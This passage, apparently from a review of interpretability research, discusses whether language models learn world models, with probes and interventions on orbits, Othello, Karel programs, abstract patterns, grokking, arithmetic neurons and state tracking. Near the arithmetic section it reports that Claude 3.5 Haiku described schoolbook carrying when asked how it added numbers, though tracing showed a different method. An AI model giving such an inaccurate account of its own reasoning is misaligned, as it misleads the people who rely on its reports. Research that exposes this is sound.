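A network can also predict well without learning the laws that a scientist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the true ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

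Force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²

If the network had learned this law to predict orbits, a little extra training should have revealed it. But the researchers found a different formula for its answers in each of five sets of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they trained a simpler model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search for a formula recovered Newton's law.

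They ran a similar test on Othello, fine-tuning models on small sets of invented labels that depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two move lists that reach the same position. The transformer scored 0.703 out of 1 on this, no better than an untrained one at 0.708. When the researchers fine-tuned models to draw the whole board, the boards they drew were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The models seemed to group together boards with the same legal moves, which is all that predicting the next move directly requires.

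This conflicts less with the earlier Othello experiments than it seems to, because the interventions showed that Othello-GPT uses a board to choose moves, while the fine-tuning tested whether a similar network also uses its board for new tasks. A probe accuracy of 99.6% per square is also consistent with incomplete boards. If the errors were independent, about 23% of boards would have at least one wrong square.

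*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't work out distances or forces.

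Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only the last two positions, probes recovered the force better than the dimensions. The network given 100 positions had learned something like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and it predicted distant positions more accurately than the other. So a network may fail a test for one world model because it has learned another that suits its task.

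The evidence for Newton's law in the second network is weaker than it looks. For a short time step, the force per unit of mass is approximately:

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)²

A network that predicts the next position from the last two has nearly computed the force, so a linear probe can recover it with little further computation. Liu and colleagues also used probes but did not change the activations to see whether the predictions would change with them.

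### More games, or a larger model?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. After 2,000 random games, between 34% and 77% of the predicted moves were illegal, depending on the model. The rate fell to between 14% and 45% after 200,000 games, and to below 0.1% for every model after the full set of about 20 million. Training a model on ordinary language first usually didn't help.

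When trained on only 20,000 games, larger versions of the same model made fewer illegal moves. The improvement with size was gradual, and models of every size tested learned to play legally when given enough games. Yuan and Søgaard also found that the final layers of different models were very similar, which they consider stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the final layer mainly encodes the next move, so models that predict the same moves should have similar final layers whether or not they represent the board.

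Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT in only one size, about a fifth that of the smallest GPT-3, so their experiments can't show whether smaller networks lacked the ability or whether it appeared suddenly. According to Singh and colleagues, Hazineh and colleagues found a linear representation of the board even in a network with one layer and one attention head, and the representation became clearer with more layers.

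Othello-GPT doesn't show that a small general-purpose model could keep track of a board or a file system. It used all its parameters for one game and was trained on millions of examples. A general language model is trained on shell sessions only among much other text, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models do better on skills that appear this rarely in the training data.

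## A model trained on programs for moving through a grid

A terminal session is more like a program than like a board game. The user gives one instruction after another, and each can change a state that later instructions depend on. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on very simple programs and searched its activations for the states that the programs pass through. They were testing the hypothesis that a model trained only to predict the next token learns what programs look like but not what they do.

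### Five instructions and half a million programs

The programs use a reduced version of Karel, a language developed at Stanford in the 1970s for teaching beginners. A robot stands on an eight-by-eight grid, where some squares hold obstacles or markers. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. There are no loops or conditions, so each instruction runs once, in order.

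Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. They ran each program on five random starting grids and recorded the five final grids. In the training text, each program follows its five pairs of grids. Every square is one token, so 640 tokens of grids come before the first instruction. The model has 350 million parameters, 14 times as many as Othello-GPT. Its parameters started at random values, and it trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the corpus.

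Suppose the robot starts in the fourth column of the fourth row, facing east, and the only obstacle is two columns to the right and one row down. A six-instruction program then produces these states:

| Instruction | Robot faces | Position relative to start | Obstacle directly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | East | Same square | No |
| `move` | East | 1 right | No |
| `putMarker` | East | 1 right | No |
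| `turnRight` | South | 1 right | No |
| `move` | South | 1 right, 1 down | No |
| `turnLeft` | East | 1 right, 1 down | Yes |
| `move` | East | 1 right, 1 down | Yes |

The training text would contain the starting grid, the final grid and the six instructions, but none of the five states in between. A probe has to recover those states from the model's activations. The example also shows why the model gets several pairs of grids. The last `move` has no effect here, but in a grid without the obstacle it would take the robot one square further east.

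### From babbling to correct programs

After training, the model received 10,000 new sets of grid pairs, made with programs of 1 to 10 instructions, and had to write a program for each set. It always chose the most probable next instruction. A program counted as correct if it produced the right final grid from all five starting grids, and 92.4% of the model's programs did.

Jin and Rinard divide the training run into three phases. In the first half, which they call babbling, the model's programs were repetitive and about 10% were correct. At one point it answered every test with nine `pickMarker` instructions. A score of 10% takes no skill, because a program that does nothing would do about as well. If the lengths and instructions of the test programs were drawn evenly, about 12% of them never move the robot and leave it facing the way it started. (Markers under the robot don't count.)

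Between 50% and 75% of the way through training, the programs became much more varied, but only 25% were correct by the end of this phase. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs rose to over 90%. Jin and Rinard call these phases syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

The paper describes the change as a phase transition, but it scores each program as all-or-nothing. If a program has six instructions and errors are independent, improving from 79% to 99% accuracy per instruction could raise the share of correct programs from 25% to over 90%. The model's predictions of the original test programs also improved at the same rate in the last quarter as in the quarter before. The underlying progress may therefore have been steady, as with some of the benchmark jumps.

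The model's programs also became shorter, on average, than the programs used to make the grid pairs. Random programs contain wasted steps, such as a left turn followed immediately by a right turn. The model increasingly left these out while getting more programs right, so it was not just reproducing typical programs from the corpus. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that always choosing the most probable instruction explains part of the shortening. Most programs that fit a given set of grids share the necessary steps, but wasted steps vary in form and position, so any particular one is seldom the most probable.

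### Reading the robot's state from the activations

Every 4,000 training steps, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote programs, averaged over all layers. An ordinary interpreter ran each unfinished program on the five starting grids to find the robot's true state. The researchers then trained probes to predict the three features in the table above, and combined the accuracies into one score:

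Score = (direction accuracy × position accuracy × obstacle accuracy)^(1/3)

At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1% and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%. These scores are for the robot's state after the model's next instruction, so predicting that state requires information about the instruction the model will choose as well as the robot's present state. Scores for the present state were slightly higher (64.4%, 83.6% and 85.6%).

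The probes could also predict states further ahead. A probe with two hidden layers scored 79.2% for the state one instruction later and 77.3% for the state two instructions later. Someone who knew the exact current state and assumed it would not change would score 83.9% and 75.6%, so the probe did better only at two instructions. This comparison is demanding because the probe is not given the true current state. However, the prompt contains the final grids, so the activations could contain information about where the robot must end up even if they did not encode any particular future instructions.

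There is better evidence that the model anticipates its own instructions. By the end of training, the probes scored lower, especially for current and future states, when Jin and Rinard made the model follow the original program instead of writing its own. One would expect this if the activations reflect what the model was about to write.

Over the second half of training, the probe scores rose together with the share of correct programs. A straight-line fit accounts for 82% to 90% of the variation, depending on the probe. But the fit uses about ten snapshots of a single run, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated. The scores from the babbling phase are uninformative because a robot that only picks up markers never moves, so even a poor probe can predict its position.

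### A probe that runs the program itself

A probe might reach these scores even if the model hadn't learned what the instructions do. The activations could contain just the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far. Because the probe is trained on the correct states, it could learn to work out the robot's position from these. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst who is given a pile of data and told to find the robot's movements in it. The analyst may succeed because the data contains the movements, or because it contains the instructions and the analyst has worked out how to follow them.

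Scrambling the labels, the usual check on a probe, can't settle this. Random labels follow no rule, so a probe would fail on them even if it could easily learn to carry out real instructions. Jin and Rinard needed labels that follow a different rule of the same kind, and they made them by changing what the instructions mean:

1. They kept the programs that the model had written, along with the activations recorded as it wrote them.
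2. They gave the instructions new meanings and ran the same programs again from the same starting grids, which produced new states.
3. They trained a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations.
4. They compared its score with that of the original probe.

If the activations hold only a record of the instructions, the new probe should do as well as the old one, since it can learn the new meanings from its training examples just as easily. But if they represent the robot's actual states, the new probe has to convert those states into different ones, and it should do worse. The researchers used two sets of new meanings:

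| Instruction | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | Move | Turn left |
| `turnRight` | Turn left | Move |
| `turnLeft` | Turn right | Turn right |
| `putMarker` | Put marker | Turn left |
| `pickMarker` | Pick marker | Turn right |

With the flip meanings, the robot in the earlier example turns north after placing its marker. It avoids the obstacle and ends two columns right and one row up from its start. With the adversarial meanings, it moves only once and ends one column left of its start, facing south.

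The new probes did worse in every case:

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The flip states should be the easier ones to recover from the original states, because swapping left and right mirrors the robot's path wherever no obstacle interferes. The flip gap was also close to zero during the babbling phase, when the model had presumably not learned what the instructions do, and it grew later. Jin and Rinard conclude that a statistically significant part of the probe's score can't come from the probe itself interpreting the program.

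The size of that part is less clear. The strongest probe lost only 1.7 points with the flip meanings and 6.2 with the adversarial ones. It could still recover most of the altered states from activations that supposedly represent the original ones, either by converting the original states or by using information about the instructions. The activations could easily contain both a record of the program and some representation of the states.

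### Problems with the altered meanings

Jin and Rinard criticise their own control in a follow-up paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024). The model had seen the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. Even if the activations contained only a copy of the text, a probe for the original states could use these grids as a hint, but they would help a probe for altered states much less. This could produce a gap between the two probes' results without the model tracking anything.

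The adversarial meanings may also be harder for a probe to track. Normally, two of the five instructions leave the robot's position and direction unchanged. Under the adversarial meanings, four turn the robot and the fifth moves it, so the probe has to follow a change at almost every step.

In the original paper, Jin and Rinard also replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model the original programs, although its training data contained no such text. The probe with two hidden layers still scored 82.5% for the state after the latest instruction the model had processed. This part of the experiment is closest to a terminal, because the model gets a starting state and a series of instructions but not the result. In the main test, it is given the result and has to find the instructions.

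With the final grids hidden, the flip gap almost disappeared. For the same state, it fell from 4.5 points in the main test to 0.7 with the linear probe, and from 1.7 to 0.1 with the strongest probe. Much of the flip gap in the main test may therefore have come from the final grids. A probe could also get the flip states by reflecting the original ones, so the small remaining gap doesn't show that the model had only a record of the instructions. The adversarial gaps remained, at 9.1 points with the linear probe and 4.8 with the strongest. They can't come from the final grids in this test, but they could still arise because the altered meanings are more difficult.

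*Latent Causal Probing* deals with both problems by using random programs, hiding the final grid and exchanging the meanings of three actions among themselves. The three actions are equally common in random programs, so the altered states should be about as hard to work out as the original ones. The original meanings still had an advantage. When the researchers exchanged only left and right, the difference was about zero again. The three-way exchange is therefore the best evidence that the activations represent the robot's states, and the left-right swap is nearly useless for telling the two hypotheses apart. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), combines the two lines of work and concludes that language models can learn the hidden variables behind their training text.

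### Remembered grids

The model might also have memorised states instead of computing them, because an intermediate state of one program can be the final state of another. Jin and Rinard guarded against this by leaving programs of fewer than six instructions out of the corpus, so the model never saw a grid labelled as the result of, say, three instructions.

The probe with two hidden layers recovered the robot's direction with 87% to 89% accuracy after each of the first six instructions. Its accuracy for position fell from 93% after one instruction to 75% after five and 63% after eight, as if errors were accumulating. The model also seems to have relied partly on memory, since the linear probe's accuracy for direction rose from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, the length of the shortest programs in the corpus.

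The high early scores for position are less impressive than they look. Only one of the five instructions moves the robot, so after one random instruction, guessing that it hasn't moved is right at least 80% of the time. Leaving short programs out of the corpus also doesn't entirely rule out memorisation, since a six-instruction program with two wasted steps ends in the same place as the four-instruction program without them. But the corpus never paired a final grid with the shorter program, so the model would at least have had to recognise that the two programs are equivalent.

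### Whether the model uses the states

Li and colleagues changed Othello-GPT's internal board and saw its moves change. In the robot study, Jin and Rinard altered the labels for the probe but did not change the model's activations. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with the model using its internal states to solve the task, but that the experiments were not designed to test whether it does.

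Other researchers have done such tests on related tasks. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes models whose activations encode which squares of a maze connect. Interventions that added a connection worked more consistently than those that removed one.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, returned to the taxi model trained on random walks, whose routes had implied an impossible map of Manhattan. They changed its activations to place the taxi at an intersection next to its destination, then checked whether its next move was correct. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which is a lenient standard. In a harder test, they inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the model a move, and looked for the intersection whose pattern grew most. This was the correct intersection for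 76.6% of streets.

If the model has learned the streets this well, its illegal turns need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model's internal patterns for 4,516 intersections overlap heavily, with most of the variation in 244 of 1,600 dimensions. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the pattern for a wrong one can dominate. Removing this interference reduced the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90% in the four kinds of failure they describe.

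They also re-examined the test in which two routes to the same intersection should allow the same continuations. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations after both routes indicated the correct intersection, yet 94 pairs failed the test. They failed because the model stopped tracking the position correctly later, on long and unusual continuations. The model's low score on this test is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong map than it first seemed.

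The taxi model's abilities also developed at different times. It represented legal moves and the direction of the destination well before it could locate itself precisely. Jin and Rinard report that the robot's states became more readable as the model got better at writing programs, but their main score averages three features, so it could hide differences in when each one developed.

### From toy programs to software

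Jin acknowledged to MIT News that the language was very simple and the model relatively small. Like the Othello experiment, this one used only one model size and a corpus limited to material related to the task.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, looked for similar information in models working on real software. They recorded 22,714 attempts at 1,231 programming tasks by two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The models read files, edited code and ran tests over dozens of steps. Linear probes predicted whether the current version of the code would pass all its tests. The best probe gave a passing version a higher score than a failing one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes also predicted the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead better than chance.

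These probes might be detecting how easy a task is, since an easy task is more likely to end in working code both now and 25 steps later. They might also be detecting test results already in the transcript. Silva and colleagues kept each task's attempts together when they divided the data, so the probes could not just memorise tasks, and probes trained on scrambled labels did no better than chance. Neither precaution rules out these simpler explanations. Altering the meaning of each instruction, as Jin and Rinard did, would be much harder with real software, where a small change to the language can stop a program from running at all.

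In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the meanings of instructions for the model instead of the probe. They gave 11 leading models programs in a small version of C, with formal rules for what each symbol does. In some tests the rules swapped familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `-` meant addition. The models predicted the final values of variables with up to 90% accuracy under the usual rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed or the programs became more complex. When the models had to write out every step of a program's execution, the best got only 35% right.

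Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on what symbols usually mean instead of following the rules in the prompt. This is a weakness when someone needs a model to follow an unfamiliar language. But if a model had learned to add whenever it sees `+`, it would fail when `+` meant subtraction, even if it kept track of every variable correctly under the usual rule.

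## Models that can solve a pattern by rule or by shortcut

A model that adds whenever it sees `+` has learned something about one symbol. A more abstract rule would also work for symbols the model has never seen together. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks on a task that a model can solve either with such a rule or with a shortcut, which works on the training data without using the rule that generated it. They then tested which one each network had learned.

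### Two patterns of arbitrary tokens

Each prompt has five tokens. The first three follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and the last two begin a new example that the model has to finish in the same way. With words as tokens, and a comma added for readability:

ABA: lamp tide lamp, fork moon → fork  
ABB: lamp tide tide, fork moon → moon

The answer depends on whether the third token repeats the first or the second. In the basic version of the task, any token can appear in either role, so no single token gives a clue to the pattern.

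Large pretrained models can already do this. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, got 95% right on a similar task with two finished examples per prompt. Some of its attention heads mark each token as A or B according to which other token it matches. A second kind, in later layers, predicts which role comes next, and a third finds the token with that role in the unfinished example. When the researchers switched off the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. The roles were only approximately abstract, since the heads that handle them also kept some information about the particular tokens.

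To find out what makes a model develop such a mechanism, Li and Webb trained transformers from random starting values on this task alone. Their standard model has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, the same design as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It solves the task as follows:

1. At the third token, three attention heads in an early layer attend to the earlier token that matches it. Their output is similar for all examples of the same pattern, whatever the tokens.
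2. At the end of the prompt, the model holds the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of its activations, one for role A and one for role B.
3. The middle layers move the token that the pattern calls for into the part that determines the output.

Probes trained on one pattern and tested on the other show this change. In the first five layers, the probes always picked out the same role under both patterns, and in the last five they always picked out the correct answer. The mechanism only partly matches Llama's, because the small model has no separate heads for predicting the next role and finding the matching token.

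OpenAI's original GPT-2 models, trained on web text, do poorly on such tasks and rarely contain attention heads that mark roles. The design can evidently support such heads, so much of the difference must come from the training data.

### Changing a role but not the text

The third token has role A in an ABA example and role B in an ABB example. Li and Webb averaged the activations at this position over 1,000 prompts of each kind, built from the same tokens, so that the two averages differed only because of the pattern. They then ran new prompts and exchanged one average for the other in every layer. For an ABA prompt:

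New activations = old activations − average for ABA + average for ABB

If the model relies on the role, it should now complete "lamp tide lamp, fork moon" with "moon", even though the text still follows ABA. The flip rate is the share of test prompts on which the model switches to the other pattern's answer.

A high flip rate is strong evidence for an abstract rule, because averages taken from one set of tokens change the model's answers for other tokens. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model could keep the same information at a different position, or in a different form for each token, and the averages would miss it.

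### The effect of more varied training data

The researchers varied the training data in four ways and, in most of these tests, measured the flip rate when a model first reached 95% accuracy.

| What varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
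| Patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always have one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The low flip rates have different causes. With 200 examples, the models memorised the training prompts and failed on new ones, so they never learned the task. With 100 tokens and two patterns, they answered new prompts correctly but had a flip rate of only 5%, so they probably solved the task another way.

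Li and Webb call this solution statistical but do not identify it. Every token appeared in both roles, so the model can't have relied on links between particular tokens and roles. It may instead have used a separate check for each token, such as whether "lamp" is in both the first and the third place. A model would need 100 checks for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and 10,000 for a vocabulary of 10,000, whereas a general comparison works for any number of tokens. The checks would be a collection of narrow rules like Othello-GPT's. If each check left its result in a different form, that would explain the low flip rate.

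The ten patterns had five tokens each (ABCBA, for example), while the original two had three, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of patterns.

### Tokens with a fixed role

For the last row of the table, the researchers gave the model a real shortcut. In the extreme case, half the tokens appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. The model could then identify the pattern from the third token alone, without comparing it with anything. Accuracy on ordinary tests stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell to almost zero.

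They then reversed the roles, so that tokens seen only as A now appeared as B. This should trip up a model that remembers each token's role, but not one that compares tokens. With a vocabulary of 100, models trained on fixed roles failed this test. With larger vocabularies, models passed even if every token had a fixed role in training. These models could also have used the shortcut, but they would have had to learn the roles of thousands of tokens one by one.

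The flip rates in this experiment add less evidence than they seem to, because the researchers measured them on the reversed prompts, which the small-vocabulary models were already getting wrong. The 98% flip rate for models without fixed roles is also surprising, because the training curves for this experiment come from models with a 100-token vocabulary, and such models had a flip rate of 5% in the vocabulary test. The researchers may have measured the two rates at different points in training, since the flip rate can keep rising long after a model learns to answer correctly.

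### Rules that arrive late

With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had levelled off. The models used their statistical solution first and turned to the rule later. Li and Webb compare this with grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using small transformers that had to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One operation was division modulo 97, where numbers start again at zero when they reach 97, like hours on a clock. A network trained on half the table answered nearly all its training examples correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps and needed nearly a million to do as well.

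A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 equals 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through this data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%.

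The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. It turns a and b into rotations around a circle, combines them, and scores each possible answer c roughly as follows:

Score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), because a single one would not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed all the others.

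Nanda and colleagues knew the final mechanism, so they could look for it at earlier stages of training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation method gradually formed, although performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

The likely cause is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. It favours the rotation method, which needs smaller parameters than memorising does. The network did not grok without weight decay or a similar pressure, and the delay disappeared with enough training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, reports that this account of two competing mechanisms also correctly predicted that a network can lose its general solution after learning it.

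Unlike in modular addition, the early solution in the pattern-completing models already works on new prompts, so accuracy doesn't reveal the later change to a rule. A score can therefore jump after a mechanism has formed gradually, as in modular addition, or stay flat while one mechanism replaces another. Weight decay can't explain the late change, because Li and Webb did not use it. They did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and might have a similar effect.

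### A small model that skips the statistical stage

Li and Webb compared their standard model with one of 0.53 million parameters, using a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The smaller model learned rules, while the larger one relied on statistics, the opposite of what one might expect.

| | 0.53 million parameters | 85.9 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 12 |
| Flip rate when accuracy levels off | 96% | 0% |
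| When the flip rate rises | Together with accuracy | After about 6.5 times as many steps |

The larger model reached 95% accuracy much earlier, but it used the statistical solution. The smaller model took longer and seems to have learned the rule without first learning the statistical solution.

Li and Webb suggest that the small model has no room for the statistical solution. This is plausible if the solution involves memorising many combinations of tokens, but if it consists of 50 separate checks, half a million parameters might well be enough. Nobody has identified the solution, so its size is unknown.

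Even so, the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that only large models can learn abstract rules. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) likewise reports that a two-layer model can learn and apply an abstract template. But neither result shows that small models generally learn rules rather than shortcuts. Li and Webb compared only two sizes on one simple task, and both models learned the rule. Like Othello-GPT, their small model also had no other task to learn.

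### The same rule without attention

In the Pythia models, the ability to copy a string appeared together with new attention patterns, but the ABA task can be learned without attention. Li and Webb also trained a plain network that receives the whole prompt at once, with each position in its own fixed slot. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Like the transformer, it failed the reversed-role test when it had learned fixed roles from a small vocabulary.

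Fixed slots suit this task because the tokens to compare are always in the same places. In a terminal session, the command that created a file could be anywhere in the transcript, which would be much harder to handle with a network that lacks attention.

The researchers also tested whether models can connect names with properties. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall". A model that prints a file must similarly connect the file's name with its contents. In this task, the intervention makes the model treat the name in the question as belonging to the other pair. The flip rate was 100% when tokens could serve as either names or properties, 44% when each had a fixed use, and 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. Varied data helped in this task too, but fixed roles did less damage than in the ABA task.

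### How language models add and subtract

Full-size language models seem to do arithmetic using neither a single rule nor simple recall. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four pretrained models, including Llama3-70B, on prompts such as `226-68=`. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

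The researchers could classify 91% of these neurons by what they respond to. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond to even numbers, particular digits or particular remainders. No single neuron does the subtraction, but several together can pick out the answer. If one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely and another does the same for results ending in 8, the most likely results are 158, 168 and 178, and a neuron for a different range can single out 158.

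Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It didn't fall further partly because other neurons still supported the right answer. The problems the model got wrong with no neurons switched off had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

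In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same neurons developed their roles gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. However, the analysis begins at the first checkpoint where the model was already good at arithmetic, so it does not show how the ability started.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. Once the last digit is known, the possible answers are 10 apart, so the method gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

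The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in citations where the model has to work out a journal's year from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model had not simply memorised the sum 36 + 59. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they found no trace of that method in the computation. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

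*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes a more orderly mechanism, in which separate groups of neurons work out the units, tens and hundreds in parallel. The two descriptions overlap, because a neuron that favours results ending in 8 could be one heuristic among many or part of a group that handles the units. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that no unified explanation exists yet.

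In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for these neurons in Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In all three, many of the same neurons were important whether a problem appeared in symbols, Python code or words. For problems that a model had solved in one form but not in another, the researchers copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. However, these neurons help write the answer into the output, so copying their activations may have just copied the answer, and the result doesn't show what went wrong in the failed attempt.

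The models' multiplication scores bear more directly on whether small models lack an ability. These are the shares of problems with answers below 1,000 that each model solved:

| Model size | In symbols | In Python | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 21% | 73% | 48% |
| 3 billion | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 75% | 97% | 65% |

Larger models did better in every form, but the researchers found the same kind of mechanism at each size, so the improvement may not have required a new one. The smallest model solved nearly three-quarters of the multiplication problems when they were written in Python, but someone who tested it only on the same problems in symbols would conclude that it mostly can't multiply.

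## Following variables through running code

A program strings together many operations like adding 36 and 59. To predict its output, a model has to know the current value of each variable as the lines change it, which researchers call state tracking. A model imitating a Linux terminal has to track files in the same way.

### Four swaps, answered at once or step by step

The Python line `a, b = b, a` exchanges the values of two variables. A program with three variables and four such lines goes through these values:

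| Line | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a, b, c = 1, 2, 3` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `a, b = b, a` | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| `b, c = c, b` | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| `a, c = c, a` | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| `a, b = b, a` | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the next line is `print(c)`, the output is 2.

A model that answers immediately has only the first column to work from. A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, so it can't follow a long chain of swaps one at a time, just as Othello-GPT couldn't update its board after every move. Each swap would use at least one layer, so a 12-layer model could follow only about a dozen swaps.

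The task is much easier if the model first writes down the other three columns, because each row depends only on the row above and a single swap. Each row the model writes becomes part of the text, so the model can use all its layers again for the next one. It can follow as many swaps as it has room to write down, but an error in one row carries over to the rows below. Degrave ruled this method out by prompting the model for the terminal's output alone.

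To answer immediately, a model has to combine steps. In the example, the first two swaps together move every value one place to the left, with a's value moving round to c, and the last two swaps do the same. The model can work out the effects of both pairs at the same time, then combine them to find that c ends up with b's original value. In the ideal case, each further layer doubles the number of swaps a model can handle, so 64 swaps take six layers and 1,024 take ten.

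A model can also work out only part of the answer. Three values can be arranged in six orders, but only three of these are possible after an even number of swaps, and a model can tell whether the number is even without following the swaps in order. The shortcut doesn't help in this example, because c has a different value in each of the three remaining orders.

### Which method transformers learn

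In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 reorderings of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after every step. They typically learned to combine neighbouring steps into groups that grew from layer to layer. Some also computed early on whether the current order was even or odd, then used the grouping method for the rest of the answer.

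The researchers used probes and also copied activations from one sequence to another. Both methods showed that the number of steps a model had resolved grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers found no sign that any model followed the steps one by one.

Which method a model learned depended more on its architecture and starting parameters than on its size, and sometimes changing only the order of the training data changed the method. With either method, models were almost perfect up to roughly the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The drop generally came at shorter lengths for models that used the even-or-odd shortcut.

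### A limit for long chains

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, describe a limit that more training can't remove. Suppose a text lists swaps among five balls and asks where one of them ends up. No transformer can answer correctly for lists of every length if these assumptions hold:

- The transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.
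- It computes with limited precision. (The number of digits may grow with the length of the list, but only as fast as its logarithm.)
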